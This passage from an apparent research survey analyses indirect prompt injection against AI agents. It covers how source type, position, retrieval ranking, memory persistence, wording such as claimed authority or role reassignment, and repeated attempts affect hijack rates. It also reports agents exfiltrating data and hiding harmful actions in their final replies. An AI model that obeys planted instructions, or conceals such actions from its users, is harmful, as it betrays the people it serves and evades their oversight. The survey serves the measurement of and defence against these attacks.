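Measuring the share in each source separately can also miss an attack. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still carry out an attacker's objective when no single piece of planted text states it in full. The tests covered seven models in email, GitHub and Slack settings, using attacks that a program had revised against each model. When the pieces arrived in separate tool outputs, the attacks succeeded in 41% to 48% of cases on average, although they never succeeded against one model and succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases against another.

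They also varied the amount of harmless filler around the pieces in a single source. The average success rate was 54% with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. The peak at 8,000 tokens is slight, and only one of the seven models had its highest rate there. The attacker supplied this filler, so the experiment doesn't measure how much honest text would dilute the attack. It does show that agents can act on planted text surrounded by thousands of harmless tokens, taking real actions such as sending out protected information or deleting data.

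### Retrieved passages and the collection behind them

Many agents draw on collections too large to fit into a context, such as a company's files or the web. A search program, called a retriever, ranks the documents against a query and passes the top few to the model. Suppose the collection has N honest documents, the attacker adds m, and the retriever returns k passages, of which j are the attacker's. The attacker's share of the collection, m/(N + m), can be very different from the attacker's share of the retrieved passages, j/k.

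Only the second share describes what the model reads. The other N + m − k documents never enter the context, so they don't lower the attacker's share of it. The table shows how much the two shares can differ when the retriever returns five passages, each from a different document. The smaller collection is the same size as the one Zhou and colleagues used.

| Planted documents | Share of 5,183 honest documents plus the planted ones | Share of a million plus the planted ones | Largest possible share of five passages |
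|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.0003% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.0005% | 100% |

Five planted documents could fill the whole list in either collection, but only if all five outranked every legitimate document. If the retriever picked documents at random, the two shares would be equal on average, and a larger collection would protect the model in proportion to its size. One planted document among 5,184 would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing among the five, and with ten planted documents, the chance of at least one appearing would still be only about 1%. Zhou and colleagues measured a 94% exposure rate, so a real search is far from a random pick when the attacker can write for the query.

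A large collection therefore protects an agent only when it contains documents that outrank the attacker's for a given query. Adding a thousand documents about other subjects lowers the attacker's share of the collection but barely changes that ranking, while adding ten good documents on the right subject can push a planted one off the list of results. Chang and colleagues found that untuned text is rarely retrieved for natural queries, which fits this explanation because such text usually ranks below documents that address the query.

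A very low poisoning ratio, the attacker's share of the collection, is weak evidence on its own of how difficult an attack is. At the same ratio, the attacker's passages can fill the retrieved list for one narrow question or never appear in it. The number of planted documents per query, the number of passages returned and the share of queries that retrieve at least one planted passage are much more informative.

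The effect of a planted passage also depends on whether the attacker wants a wrong answer or a different task. Phan and colleagues distinguish knowledge poisoning from prompt injection. Knowledge poisoning changes the answer to the user's question, for example by giving a false date, so the planted passage is about the same subject as the question. Prompt injection changes the task, and its text may have nothing to do with the question.

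The attacker's share of the retrieved passages is likely to matter more for wrong answers than for hijacked actions. If one of five passages gives a false date, a model can check it against the other four, which may give the true one. An attacker who controls three or more of the five removes much of this protection. Honest passages rarely contradict an instruction to forward a file, because they don't discuss whether the model should do so. Researchers therefore can't use the success rate for false answers at a given attacker share to estimate how often an agent would take a harmful action.

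Retrieving more passages reduces the share that a single planted passage makes up, but increases the chance that a planted passage reaches the model. If a retriever returns 20 passages instead of five, a single planted one makes up 5% of them instead of 20%, but a planted passage that ranks twelfth now reaches the model too. The additional legitimate passages may be worth that risk when the attacker is trying to cause a wrong answer. When the attacker plants an instruction, however, the experiments with longer contexts suggest that the lower share would help the defender little, while the attacker would still have more chances to reach the model.

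## Where the text sits and when the agent meets it

Adding thousands of harmless words around a planted instruction barely lowers its success rate, but moving the instruction can change the rate a lot. Researchers have moved planted text within a document, from one source to another, and from the first tool output of a task to a later one. Some of these moves change how an agent responds to the text, while others mainly change whether the agent reads it.

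### Beginning, middle or end

In the 2024 AgentDojo benchmark, injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% across all cases. The benchmark defines an injection's relative position as the number of the token on which the planted text ends, divided by the total number of tokens the tool returns. Text that ends on token 300 of a 400-token email therefore has a relative position of 0.75.

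However, AgentDojo fixes the place of each injection, so injections at different positions also come from different documents and tasks. The measure also mixes position with the attacker's share of the tool output, since an attacker who writes the entire output always has a relative position of 1.

Liu and colleagues avoided the first problem by moving the planted text within documents of the same kind. In the paper review task, for example, they put it in the introduction, the methodology or the conclusion. In code review, they put it on the first line, in the middle or on the last line. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B with 100 documents per task.

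| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Resume screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The code review difference is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of about 43–62% at the front and 79–92% at the end. But the end was never more than 2 points better than the middle, so the difference comes mainly from the front being weaker. The difference in the email task could be chance, and resume screening can't show an effect because the attack always worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier legitimate instructions are less likely to override text that comes late in a long input. As in their other tests, the model had no tools.

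Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on working agents, counting only runs in which the agent had read the planted text. With GPT-4o in office and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 39.5% of these runs when the text was at the start of a source, 40.1% when it was in the middle and 51.2% when it was at the end. With GPT-5.4, the rates for the same three positions rose from 2.3% to 3.3% to 5.7% in workflow tasks but varied little in coding tasks, at 12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, because text at the end of a source is closest to the agent's next action.

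In both experiments, attacker text at the end worked at least about as well as text anywhere else. Text in the middle worked nearly as well as text at the end in code review, but no better than text at the start in GPT-4o's office and travel tasks. The advantage of the end ranged from almost nothing to 34 percentage points, so a figure from one kind of document doesn't reliably predict the figure for another.

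### The same words in different sources

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent responds differently to the same words in different sources. They built three testbeds with ten long tasks each:

- In coding, each task combines two to five programming problems, and the agent reads documentation, code and data files.
- In tool use, each task combines six to eight AgentDojo tasks, and the agent reads web pages, reviews, emails, calendar entries and files.
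- In workflow, the agent works across GitHub, the chat service Slack, the team wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira.

Together the testbeds have 36 places for planted text and 24 attacker goals. Guo and colleagues used the same attack wording throughout and checked whether each attack succeeded using programs rather than a language model. The next table shows GPT-5.4's results for four of the seven coding goals. For comparison, the last row shows the results when they put the text at the end of the user's own request, which an outside attacker normally can't do.

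| Where the text sits | List all files | Write an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Write biased selection code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| User's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file, averaged over all seven goals. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect: agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. README and TODO files often tell programmers what to do, so an instruction is less out of place there than in a table of temperatures. Guo and colleagues inferred this trust from behavior and did not look for it inside the model.

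GPT-5.4 copied the account file every time the text was in the user's request, but at most 17% of the time when it was in a file. Whether the model took the action therefore depended on where the text appeared to come from.

In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o followed the attacker's text in web pages and reviews 55–64% of the time, depending on the type of goal, and in emails 19–36% of the time. The email figures come from a single planted message, a fake Facebook notification, so they may reflect that message rather than email in general. In the workflow testbed, GPT-5.4 passed on a phishing notice in 23% of cases when it came from a GitHub comment, 17% from a Slack message, 9% from a Confluence page and never from a Jira ticket. No other goal in that testbed succeeded more than 7% of the time from any source.

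When an attack failed after the agent had read the text, the agent usually ignored the injected instruction without comment. GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% of these failures, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly rejected it in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and rejected it in 33.2%. A user who relies on warnings from the agent would therefore miss most of these failed attempts.

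### How well the request fits its surroundings

The biased code goal breaks the general pattern, since it worked best in code files and never worked in the README. A source may work for one request and fail for another because the request has to look like a plausible next step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested this more directly. They ran browser agents in a simulated online store, where an attacker could write only what ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a particular product in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the product was from a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%.

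Information near the malicious text can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues paired a malicious review with a star rating that either matched its negative tone or contradicted it. The contradictory rating cut the success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but left it at 86% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. This gives little protection in practice because whoever writes a review also chooses its rating.

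Differences between sources therefore partly reflect which requests seem normal in each one, so a ranking of sources based on one set of attacker goals may not hold for another.

### Differences between agents

The most effective source also depends on the agent. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.6 all followed planted text more often in README and TODO files than in code and data files. Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, so text planted there would rarely reach it. It opened code and data files in 77–88% of runs.

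These differences between sources are small next to the differences between models. Guo and colleagues measured the overall success rate of their fixed wording once an agent had read it:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
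| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

Placement can't make much difference when an attack almost never works. The clearest evidence on placement in the tool-use testbed comes from GPT-4o, which is also the oldest model in the table. Placement could still matter for a better-worded attack, even where one fixed wording had a success rate of zero.

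The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5 with Gemini-2.5-Flash raised the attack success rate from 42% to 69% in NanoBrowser, which has separate planning and navigation modules. In BrowserUse, which runs a single loop, the same change raised the rate only from 53% to 54%.

### Read order, task length and file length

An agent may tend to open some sources before others, so an apparent difference between sources could come from the order of reading. To check this, Guo and colleagues wrote 24 versions of one workflow task with four sources, one for each possible reading order. They tested five attacker goals at three positions within each source, for a total of 24 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,440 runs of GPT-5.4.

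Among runs in which the agent read the text, the attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the text's source came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when fourth. The 95% intervals overlap and the rates show no steady trend. In the same runs, the success rate was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. Guo and colleagues conclude that the source matters more than the reading order, but the intervals for the four sources also overlap, though only barely between Slack and Jira. With rates this low, the experiment rules out a large effect of reading order in this task but not a difference of a few points.

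Task length had a clearer effect. GPT-5.4 followed planted text in 23.8% of cases when a coding task consisted of one problem, 12.2% when it combined two or three, and 10.7% when it combined four or five. These rates include only cases where the agent had read the planted text, so lower exposure doesn't explain the fall.

File length made little difference. Across 15 files that were originally part of the coding projects, attacks succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The sample is too small to settle the question alone, but the result fits the experiments in which thousands of extra words barely changed the success rate.

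### Reaching the text in the first place

All the rates from Guo and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never read the attacker's text. Those runs can be common in long tasks, because a browser agent may search for the wrong product, get stuck on a form or run out of steps before it reaches the page with the planted review.

Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at different points of the same shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started on the store's home page and in 97.2% when it started directly at the planted text. After inspecting the runs, they attribute the difference to the agent failing before it reached the text, rather than to it being more susceptible after reading the text.

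If so, dividing the first rate by the second estimates how often the agent reached the text in the full task, 0.708 / 0.972 ≈ 0.73. The agent would then have missed the text in roughly a quarter of runs. Wang and colleagues point out that a more capable agent would fail less often before reaching the text, so attacks on it could succeed more often even if it were no easier to persuade. They treat their figures as a lower bound for such agents.

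### The step at which the text arrives

Rashidi's results for the first and second tool calls, described earlier, come from an experiment with five depths, where depth 1 is the first tool call and depth 5 is the fifth. In each of the 20 scenarios, a sequence of three tools would solve the user's task.

| Depth | Runs | Reached the text | Hijacks | ASR | Hijacks among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
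| 1 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lower exposure again explains most of the fall in ASR. If the agent had followed the text 67% of the time when it reached it, at every depth, the ASR at depth 3 would have been 0.35 × 0.67 = 23%. Lower exposure alone accounts for 37 of the 50 percentage points lost between depths 1 and 3. In one scenario, for example, the agent answered a question about the week's meetings after looking at the calendar and never opened the contact list.

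The remaining 13 points might mean that agents become harder to hijack as a task goes on. Rashidi hypothesizes that earlier harmless outputs establish what the task is about, which makes a stray instruction look irrelevant. But the samples are tiny, and the 95% intervals for the last column all overlap, at about 44–84% for depth 1, 25–84% for depth 2 and 8–64% for depth 3. The tasks that reach a third tool also differ from those that end after one, as Rashidi acknowledges. A fair test would add harmless outputs before the planted text while keeping the task the same.

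The zeros at depths 4 and 5 are even weaker evidence of resistance, because no task needed more than three tools. The agent got that far only when it made extra calls, which it did in five of 40 runs. Rashidi also inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, not from a record of what the agent had read. In one depth-3 scenario, the agent called the tool with the planted text first and skipped the others, so the step count doesn't always match when the agent met the text.

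Depth alone doesn't protect an agent, because some tasks regularly take it past the first tool. To summarize a report, for example, the agent has to search for the file and then open it. In the four file scenarios, the attack succeeded twice at depth 1, three times at depth 2 and once at depth 3. Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool output as a low-overhead defense, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred there, but adds that file tasks would need protection at depth 2 too.

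Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every depth. At depth 1, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it couldn't have encountered the injected text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the instruction. Rashidi warns that Haiku's ASR would move toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced it to use its tools every time. That prediction goes beyond the data from those 11 runs, although so few runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

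### Text that stays in the context

An agent can read planted text at one step and act on it at a later one. Tool results usually stay in the context, so the model processes an email opened at step 1 again each time it chooses a later action. Text that the agent reads early could therefore have more chances to hijack it.

Figures in *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) seem to support this. The paper, which proposes keeping tool outputs out of the main agent's context, sorts undefended AgentDojo runs by the number of tool-call rounds and by the round in which the agent first met the injection.

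| Rounds in the run | Met in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to persistence, since text from the first round of a long run has the most chances to hijack the agent. If each later round gave the attacker an independent chance p, the success rate with r rounds left would be 1 − (1 − p)^r. In the four-round runs, text met in round 3 has one round left and succeeds 5.9% of the time, so p = 5.9%. The formula then predicts 11% for round 2 and 17% for round 1, but the actual rates are 15.4% and 60.5%, so repeated equal chances can't explain the first-round result.

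Part of this pattern may come from how the runs were sorted. An AgentDojo hijack requires at least one tool call after the agent has read the text. If the number of rounds includes calls the agent made for the attacker, text read in the last round can never succeed, which would explain the zeros. Those extra calls would also lengthen hijacked runs and so place more successful attacks in the groups with more rounds. The table would then overstate both the advantage of early text and the risk of long tasks.

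Guo and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. They grouped tasks by the number of problems the user had set, which a hijack can't change, and found lower success rates in longer tasks. When they changed the reading order, text the agent read first did only slightly better than text it read last. They used GPT-5.4 and different tasks, so their results don't rule out a strong persistence effect in older models. A direct test would, in half the runs, delete the planted text from the context after one step, and then compare the success rates.

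These findings are consistent, even though attacker text works better late in a document and worse late in a task. An agent usually reads all of a document it opens, so moving text to the end doesn't make it much less likely to be read. But the agent stops making tool calls once it finishes its task, so it may never read text in a later tool output.

### Text that stays in memory

Many assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all remember user preferences. If an assistant saves a planted instruction as a note, the instruction can affect later conversations long after the original email has left the context.

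*MemHarmBench* (2026), a test suite for agents with memory, therefore tracks three events separately: the agent first meets the text, keeps it in memory, and later adopts it in a decision. An agent might keep an outsider's instruction as if it were a rule or preference of the user. The earlier equation for ASR then needs more factors:

ASR = P(read) × P(saved | read) × P(recalled | saved) × P(hijack | recalled).

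Each added factor is another point where the attack can fail. The four probabilities would have to average about 96% for an overall rate of 85%.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, found that this can happen. They tested an email assistant with four kinds of memory. The attacker sent one email, which the assistant read in an ordinary session. Up to 100 harmless sessions followed before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as income, an illness or a court case. The attack counted as successful only if the assistant then emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message.

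After 100 harmless sessions, the highest attack success rates among the four memory designs were 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% for GPT-5-mini. Das and colleagues used a program to tailor the emails to each memory design and assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. The rates are therefore an upper bound, and an ordinary mass email would presumably do worse. Four restrictions on memory cut the rate to 0–5% in most configurations, but the loss of utility varied widely by task.

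Memory also lets an attacker wait for the right moment. Suppose a user discusses money in 2% of sessions. An attack that works only in the session where the assistant reads the email has a 2% chance of coinciding with such a discussion. If the instruction stays in memory for 100 sessions, the chance that the user discusses money in at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Coding agents often keep their notes in plain-text files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. *Bad Memory* (2026), which studies notes that an agent reads and maintains itself, describes how memory turns an attack on one session into a lasting compromise. It discusses an earlier demonstration in which a malicious software package altered an agent's memory files, and the change survived across projects, sessions and reboots. That attacker could run code on the victim's computer, which is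 much more than planting text. But if an agent copied a planted instruction into its own notes, the instruction would be in a file that the agent is told to read. Guo and colleagues did not test such files, although documentation was the most effective kind of file in their coding tests with GPT-5.4.

### Whether an attacker can choose the place

An attacker who sends an email can easily choose what its last line says, but has less control over where the email appears in a tool's output. If the assistant loads a dozen emails at once, the sender doesn't know which one will come last. The AgentDojo paper mentions that attackers might influence the order when a tool sorts its results by name or date, but the benchmark did not test this.

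An attacker's choice of source depends on access. Anyone can send an email or review a product, but changing a README file requires permission from the project's owners, unless the user downloads the attacker's own project. The attacker has even less control over the step at which the agent opens a source, because that depends on the user's request and the agent's choices.

When attackers can choose the source, knowing which ones work can help them considerably. Guo and colleagues compared a randomly chosen source with the one that had worked best in earlier trials, placing the same wording at the end of the source each time. Using the best source raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 25.6% to 34.7% on attacker goals not used in the earlier trials, and from 38.8% to 77.1% on new user tasks.

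That knowledge came from many trials on the same testbed. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick a placement without such trials, its single attempts in the tool-use tasks succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking of sources. GPT-5.4 had no consistent advantage in the other two testbeds. An attacker can gain similar knowledge by building a copy of a public assistant and testing it, but the results may not carry over to a different agent. A spammer who doesn't know which assistant will open a message can put the instruction on the last line, but has little other information to guide the placement.

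## Wording and repeated attempts

An attacker who can't choose where planted text appears can still choose its words, and can often try again after a failure. In one set of tests, a change of wording raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Repeated attempts also help, but less than a simple probability calculation would suggest, because some attacks fail every time.

### Wording in long documents

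Liu and colleagues tried six wordings in each of their document tasks. The plainest is just a request for the outcome the attacker wants. Three variants each add a small trick, and another combines all three. The longest is written as though it came from someone in authority. The table shows the results for resume screening, where each rate is based on 100 synthetic resumes. The word counts come from the paper review versions of these wordings.

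| Wording | Words | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Plain request | 11 | 18% | 12% | 58% |
| Three short variants | 11–16 | 19–27% | 11–15% | 59–88% |
| Combination of the three | 20 | 29% | 18% | 92% |
| Claimed authority | about 130 | 98% | 76% | 100% |

For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 18% with the plain request to 98% with claimed authority. In the paper review task, the authority text is also about 12 times as long as the plain request, so length may explain some of the increase. To test style alone, researchers would have to pad the plain request to the same length.

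The shorter wordings are a better test because they differ by nine words at most. Their success rates ranged from 58% to 92% against Qwen3-8B, where a variant four words longer than the plain request reached 88%. Against GPT-4.1 they ranged from 18% to 29%, a difference that could be chance with 100 resumes. On real resumes, the plain request succeeded 12% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, the 20-word combination 40%, and the longer claimed-authority text only 42%.

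The best wording also depends on what the attacker wants. In the email task, one goal was to get a particular phrase into the model's draft reply. Against Qwen3-8B, claimed authority succeeded 70% of the time, the plain request 24% and the combination of tricks 1%. Adding tricks to a request can make it less effective.

Claimed authority was the most effective wording, or tied for most effective, in all of these tests. In the email summary task, it succeeded against GPT-4.1 68% of the time, while none of the short wordings succeeded more than 2% of the time. It also produced the 61% average for GPT-5.6 mentioned earlier and averaged 98% against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

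A search program with access to the model's internals did only slightly better than attacks written in ordinary sentences. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate from 70% to 81% in the email task and from 87% to 92% in code review. An attacker without such access can therefore do nearly as well, at least against a small, undefended model.

### Wording for an agent with tools

The models in those tests only read documents. Rashidi also varied the wording for the tool-using GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier, with the planted text in the first tool result. The 20 scenarios, the requested action and the recipient or file stayed the same. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs (25%), a request presented as helpful to the user in 11 (55%), and a claim of authority in 12 (60%). Text that gave the agent a new role succeeded in 15 (75%). The plain, helpful and new-role texts follow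 templates of one or two sentences, so they differ little in length.

Rashidi compared each wording only with claimed authority and reports no statistically significant differences. The plain request came closest, at p = 0.054. The same test gives p ≈ 0.004 for the difference between the lowest result, 5 out of 20 for the plain request, and the highest, 15 out of 20 for the new role. Correcting for the six possible pairs raises this to about 0.02. The wording therefore probably mattered, but 20 runs each are too few to say how much. The 95% intervals are 11–47% for the plain request and 53–89% for the new role.

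The role confusion described earlier may be one reason wording matters so much, since agents follow planted commands more often when the model internally represents the text as the user's. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Rashidi looked inside the models to check this.

### The public competition

Researchers who test a few prewritten wordings may miss the ones that work best. The security company Gray Swan instead ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

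Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controlled a fixed part of a single source, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. The harmful action was always close to the agent's normal work, such as inserting a backdoor while fixing a bug.

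For most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of the attack or the action. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because users often see only the final reply, and if it revealed the harm, they would have a chance to undo it.

The reported rates count an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also conceals it from the user, so an attacker who doesn't care about being discovered would succeed more often than those rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reported rate was 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in about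 2% of attempts.

Other rules made the attacks easier. Participants saw the whole conversation, knew which tool call to aim for, and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response to each attempt. The organizers had asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to send an attempt for judging, and they sent only 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts. The success rates count the rest as failures. This may have lowered the rates, but probably not by much, because participants had little reason to hold back an attack that worked. Among the attempts sent for judging, 12.8% succeeded.

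### Broad styles and reusable texts

Dziemian and colleagues also labeled each attempt with about four of 27 broad strategies. Attempts using the most successful strategy worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The best strategies mostly differed from one type of agent to another. An attack's general strategy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work, even though one text can succeed far more often than another.

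A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to measure how well attacks transfer. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it first succeeded against.

Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on other models too. The 44 attacks in this set that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A test that only reuses attacks that worked on weak models can therefore make a resistant model look almost immune.

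### The arithmetic of repetition

The formula used earlier for repeated rounds also applies to repeated attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to three success rates from the competition.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
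| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

On this calculation, a 0.5% rate gives little protection against an attacker who can try a few hundred times. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In the competition, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which doesn't confirm independence because the expected number of successes in k attempts is kp either way. Opus 4.5's roughly 60 successes in 12,000 attempts could be 60 separate discoveries or a few good texts that participants reused many times.

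Several results suggest that the attempts were far from independent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. A text that has already worked on Opus 4.5 is thus about 100 times as likely to succeed as an average attempt. As a simplified example, suppose that 1% of texts work half the time and the other 99% never work. The average rate is still 0.5%. An attacker who tries 100 different texts once each has a 39% chance of success, but one who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has about a 1% chance.

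Repeating the same text helps even less if the model's output barely varies. Rashidi set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The attack at the first tool call succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios when the agent was limited to three turns, 12 when limited to five, and 13 when limited to seven. Three attempts at the same scenario would therefore have helped the attacker very little.

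Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Participants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt and the 12,000 attempts spread evenly, about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. If attacks cannot succeed in those 24 scenarios and the other 13 are equally easy, the success rate per attempt in each of the 13 would be about 1.4%. An attacker in a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 27% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 35% chance within 1,000. At a uniform 0.5% rate, those chances would be 39% and 99%.

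The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives an upper bound whenever the success rate varies between scenarios but stays constant within each one. Its curve flattens as p rises, so applying it to the average rate gives a higher result than applying it to each scenario separately and averaging.

Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn. In the competition, successes against several models rose faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants discovered effective strategies and began to reuse them. Most of the early attempts failed, but they helped participants find texts with a much higher success rate.

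The formula also covers only repeated attempts on one target. If an attacker sends the same text to many people, the expected number of hijacks is the number of agents that read it multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At a 0.5% success rate, that would be 50 hijacks for every 10,000 agents. A real attacker would know less than the participants did and would probably have a lower success rate.

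### Repeating an attack or rewriting it

CAISI measured the effects of repetition and new wording on one model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the repetition test described earlier, 25 attempts per goal raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That is slightly below the 82% expected from two independent attempts that each have a 57% chance of success.

Differences between the goals could easily explain this. If each attempt had a 71% chance of success on each of four goals and no chance on the fifth, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI's results were less extreme, but the goals did vary greatly in difficulty, from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The success rate for stealing data was low, though a single success would do far more damage than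 the harmless email.

New wording had a larger effect. CAISI staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on other office tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack suites, which the team had not designed them for.

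New attacks raised the success rate by 70 percentage points and repetition raised it by 23, though the two experiments used different tasks and started from different rates. The 11% rate was a poor guide to how well the model resists attacks, because it measured only resistance to existing ones. Later sections cover attacks written to defeat a particular defense, which raise the same problem.

### Developers' figures from 2026

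Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers two models that the company released to ChatGPT users in October. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the card's scores for indirect prompt injection are 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If these are the shares of attacks the models resisted, attacks succeeded 2.87% and 4.20% of the time. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so these scores no longer describe the company's newest models.

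For the previous generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Compared across generations, the figures suggest that Sol improved slightly and Luna got worse, but this conclusion is reliable only if the attacks and test environments stayed the same. TechRepublic also notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

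The attacks may well have changed between the two generations. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to find successful attacks, partly because the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. A stronger attacker can make a better-protected model look worse. 鲍 reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to test the GPT-6 models and to train them to resist attacks. A model trained against one attacker may do less well against another, such as a person with a different style.

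An average near 3% also doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. It could mean a small risk in every scenario or near-certain failure in a few. The source mentions results for different numbers of attempts only for multi-turn jailbreaks, not for indirect injection.

Superalign's blog gives secondhand figures by number of attempts for an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes them to Anthropic's own tests. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 when additional safeguards were on. About eight independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would have been enough to reach the 78.6% rate. In a restricted coding setting, the rate was still 0% after 200 attempts. If these figures are accurate, the type of agent mattered more than the number of attempts.

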